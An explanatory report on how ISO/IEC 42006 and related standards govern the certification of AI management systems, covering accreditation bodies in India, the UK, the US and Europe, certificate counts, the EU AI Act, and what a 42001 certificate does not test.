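Two weeks after ISO and IEC published 42006, BSI (2025), the United Kingdom's national body, argued that the market badly needed it, warning of a "wild west" of unchecked providers whose audits could differ radically in quality. BSI said that there were too few qualified auditors and that hundreds of British firms offered AI assurance, many of them AI developers whose independence was doubtful. The minimum qualifications and the ban on consultancy in 42006 address these complaints about qualifications and independence, at least for firms that seek accreditation.

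BSI also cited a survey of 8,911 working professionals in eight countries, in which 63 percent of senior leaders said they would trust AI tools more if an external organisation validated them. A 42001 auditor examines a company's management and does not validate its tools, so this result is weaker support than it looks. A more relevant result is that only 22 percent of business leaders said their organisation had an established AI governance programme.

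BSI has a commercial interest in the argument. It convened the British experts who contributed to 42006, and it sells both copies of the standard and certification against 42001. BSI had certified KPMG Australia by July 2025, but UKAS, the British accreditation body, accredited BSI for this work only later that year. BSI also has Dutch accreditation, which may have come earlier. An established certifier benefits when entry rules keep out cheaper rivals, even if the rules don't improve audits.

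BSI's warning of a "wild west" may still be right. Jose Costa of MHM Advisory gave a similar warning about low-cost, unaccredited offers, according to Sartoretto, but he also sells accredited certificates. BSI gave no example of a bad audit, so its warning is best read as a prediction.

### How accreditation bodies have adopted 42006

In India, NABCB's *Accreditation Criteria For Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS)* (2026) requires certifiers to meet both ISO/IEC 42006 and ISO/IEC 17021-1. The draft international standard (DIS) of 42006 applied until the final version was published. The transition policy in NABCB's *News Updates April 2026* (2026) gives certifiers until 31 July 2027, about two years after publication, to switch to the published version. NABCB accredited the Indian arm of Bureau Veritas, an inspection and certification company, in April 2026.

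NABCB does not divide this accreditation by sector, so an accredited certifier can audit AI management at both hospitals and banks, provided its audit team knows each field, as ISO/IEC 42006 requires.

In the United States, ANAB's programme page for certifiers, *ISO/IEC 42001*, lists the 2025 edition of 42006 among the requirements but gives no deadline. ANAB accredited BSI in March 2026, and BSI (2026) says this made it the first certifier accredited by the American, British and Dutch bodies. New firms are still entering the market. The accounting and advisory firm Aprio gained accreditation for 42001 in July 2026 (O'Bannon, *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*, 2026). A year earlier, BSI had said that large accountancy firms were moving into AI auditing.

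The British programme began with a pilot. In September 2025 UKAS said that seven certifiers were close to accreditation and twelve more had applications under way. Its assessors were watching audits in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and India. BSI was accredited first, and LRQA, another of the seven, has since followed. When it announced BSI's accreditation, UKAS referred to 17021-1 and did not mention 42006, which ISO and IEC had already published. UKAS may well apply 42006 in its assessments, but the announcement does not show whether it does.

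During this transition, two accredited certificates can come from certifiers that met different requirements. One certifier may have met the final text of 42006, and another only the draft or 17021-1 alone. A common deadline for meeting the final text would help. NABCB has committed to adopting any mandatory document on AI management systems that the International Accreditation Forum issues. The forum, which ran the recognition agreement for certifiers, has merged with its counterpart for laboratories to form Global Accreditation Cooperation (Global ACI).

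### How many certificates there are

The ISO Survey is the standard count of management system certificates. Its latest edition is the first to cover ISO/IEC 42001, according to Global ACI's October announcement, *ISO Survey 2025* (2026). The survey counts more than 3.28 million valid certificates at the end of 2025 across all the standards it covers.

Global ACI highlights figures for the three largest standards, which cover quality, environmental management, and workplace health and safety, but not a total or a list of leading countries for 42001. Those three standards account for about 2.95 million certificates, which leaves roughly 330,000 for all others. The 42001 total can be no higher than that, and is probably far lower, because the remainder also includes certificates for long-established standards.

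The survey would miss part of the market even if its count were exact. It includes only certificates from certifiers whose accreditation bodies have signed the international recognition agreement, so it leaves out the unchecked providers BSI warned about. It also stops at 31 December 2025, before ANAB accredited DQS and BSI and before NABCB accredited Bureau Veritas.

The data may also have a gap for Germany. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), an infographic about the previous edition of the survey, cites the accreditation forum's CertSearch database as its source. The forum has required certifiers to use CertSearch since October 2024, and NABCB enforces the rule. The German accreditation body, DAkkS, says in *No obligation to use the IAF CertSearch database* that it does not enforce the rule. It also warns certifiers that even voluntary uploads may be unlawful, because the database stores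 the data outside the EU. If the 2025 survey used the same source, a low German figure could reflect this policy as much as low demand.

BSI's surveys suggest wider interest, with 26 percent of organisations reporting steps to align with 42001. But a company can take such steps without hiring an auditor, so the figure is weak evidence of the number of certificates.

### Evidence that companies use 42005

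Nobody issues certificates for 42005, so there is no register or survey of its users. A company can follow 42005 to meet the impact assessment requirement in 42001, but it could also pass the audit with its own method.

Little public evidence shows how many companies do either. When the South Korean security company Suprema obtained 42001 certification in July 2026, the published account covered policies, accountability, risk controls and oversight, but did not explain how the company assesses impact. AWS's announcement of its surveillance audit did not mention 42005.

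Lawyers and consultants writing about the standard mostly offer advice to future users. In an article on the ISO guidance, for instance, the law firm CMS expects companies to struggle with poor data records, divided responsibilities and keeping assessments current. It recommends starting with a pilot on one system but describes no company that has done so.

CMS also writes, inaccurately, that organisations "must" take several steps that 42005 only recommends. It advises companies to use 42005 to show due diligence and to satisfy clients and partners, who may come to require those steps. If the Toronto bank wrote 42005 into its contract with Elbrank, for example, the recommendations would bind Elbrank as firmly as any requirement in 42001.

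### Europe and the AI Act

European adoption of 42006 is under way. The European standards committee CEN opened its draft, *prEN ISO/IEC 42006* (2026), for comment from 11 August to 10 October 2026. DIN (2026) published the German version on 24 July and closed its own comment period on 24 September, presumably to leave time to settle a German position. A formal vote comes next.

Other countries are adopting the text directly. Singapore Standards eShop's *Draft SS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* is an identical national version, and BSI already sells a British one. Germany did the same with 42001, for which DIN (2025) issued a draft in German and English nearly two years after the international edition. National adoption makes a standard easier to buy, translate and cite in a contract, but does not make it law.

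European adoption of 42006 would not make a 42001 certificate proof of compliance with the EU AI Act. Under the Act, authorities presume that a company following a harmonised standard meets the duties that standard covers. Harmonised standards are European standards that the European Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. Publication by CEN alone would not give a European version of 42006 this effect, and its requirements are for certifiers in any case.

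The certifier DQS acknowledges in *ISO 42001 explained*, a guide for potential customers, that the standard "does not by itself confer compliance with the AI Act", though it calls the two well aligned. BSI, another certifier, is seeking separate approval as a notified body, an organisation authorised to assess high-risk AI systems under the Act, according to its statement in ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* (2025). BSI would not need this approval if 42001 certification served the same purpose.

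An assessment under 42005 corresponds more closely to a specific legal duty. Article 27 of the Act requires some users of high-risk AI to assess its impact on fundamental rights before first use. The duty falls mainly on public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Once the Act's high-risk duties apply, a city council that used Elbrank's hiring software to rank applicants would have to do this assessment, but Elbrank, as the seller, would not, nor would an ordinary logistics firm that bought the software.

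The council would have to describe how, how often and for how long it will use the software, who is likely to be affected and what harm they could suffer. It would also have to explain how people will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong, and notify the authority that supervises the market. Elbrank's 42005 record would already cover affected groups, likely harms and measures against them. The Act lets a user rely on a provider's existing assessment in similar cases, so the council could reuse much of that record. But the record would not be enough on its own, because Elbrank cannot know how the council's staff will handle complaints and may not have considered every right the council must protect.

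### What a certificate leaves untested

Suprema's certificate covers AI in biometric access control, which opens doors by recognising faces or fingerprints. Like Elbrank's, it concerns only how the company governs its AI. Lagonsin (2026) notes in *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control* that it is not regulatory approval. A buyer who wants to know how often the system admits the wrong person, or whether it works less well for some groups, will need other evidence.

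Sellers do not always keep this distinction clear. In the ITWeb statement, BSI says certification demonstrates that clients' AI systems "are developed and managed responsibly, transparently and ethically". UKAS goes further and describes 42001 as a framework for "ensuring that systems are safe", which an audit of management cannot do. NABCB forbids using its accreditation symbol on products and packaging, or in any way that suggests a product has been approved, but a press release can give the same impression without the symbol.

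There is still a good argument for auditing management, because AI products change often and a test of last spring's model may be a poor guide to this autumn's. A management system is supposed to catch problems each time the product changes. Auditors are also meant to consider what the AI systems do. The clauses of 42006 that NABCB reproduces require the audit team to be able to trace signs of incidents that seriously harmed people back to the relevant part of the management system. If parents returning to work complained that Elbrank's software ranked them last, the auditors should be able to trace the complaint to an impact assessment that had overlooked such parents. But someone has to notice the harm first, and rejected applicants rarely learn how software ranked them.

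Elbrank also chooses and pays its certifier, and can hire another if it dislikes the result. The general rules in 17021-1 require a certifier to examine its sources of income and show that financial pressure does not compromise its impartiality. It must consult interested parties about threats to impartiality, without letting one interest dominate. It may not suggest that certification will be easier or cheaper if the client uses a particular consultant.

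ISO/IEC 42006 adds a requirement that certifiers hold insurance, or an equivalent arrangement, in proportion to the turnover of the clients they audit. The cover is for damage that follows from a failure to comply with ISO/IEC 42001. It explicitly excludes product liability, so it would not pay out simply because a certified company's software made bad decisions.

These rules deal better with side businesses, such as consultancy, than with the audit fee itself. They can ban a certifier from advising Elbrank, but Elbrank still pays for the audit, and the certifier has to show that this makes no difference. The main outside check is accreditation. Losing it would cost a certifier far more than one client's fee, which is a strong reason to be honest if the accreditation body is likely to find out. But accreditation bodies charge certifiers too, and BSI's three accreditations show that a large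 certifier can work with several. AWS's surveillance audit had no findings, but a customer cannot tell from the announcement whether that reflects a well-run management system or a lenient auditor.

### Schemes for AI systems themselves

Sartoretto writes that a key lesson of the Canadian trial was that 42001 is "intentionally general". She says organisations should combine it, in riskier uses, with a sector- or application-specific scheme that adds testable criteria and sampling rules, as food safety programmes do.

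ISO/IEC 42007, which Kuch's project is preparing with CASCO, is for people who write such schemes. According to DAkkS, it will supplement ISO/IEC 17067, a standard on product certification schemes.

A scheme for hiring software might require an assessor to submit pairs of CVs that differ only in a career gap and compare their ranks. It would have to define how many pairs to use, how large a difference counts as a failure, and when a new version of the software needs another test. Elbrank could fail such a test even if it met every requirement of 42001.

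ISO/IEC 42007 is guidance, so it will help scheme owners make these choices but will not set the pass mark for hiring software. A regulator, trade association or certification body would still have to write a scheme that does, and persuade companies to use it. DAkkS reported that the text was moving to the committee draft stage and expects publication in late 2027. ISO/IEC 42005 took about 15 months from DIS to publication. At that pace, 42007 would have to reach DIS by about September 2026 to be published on time.
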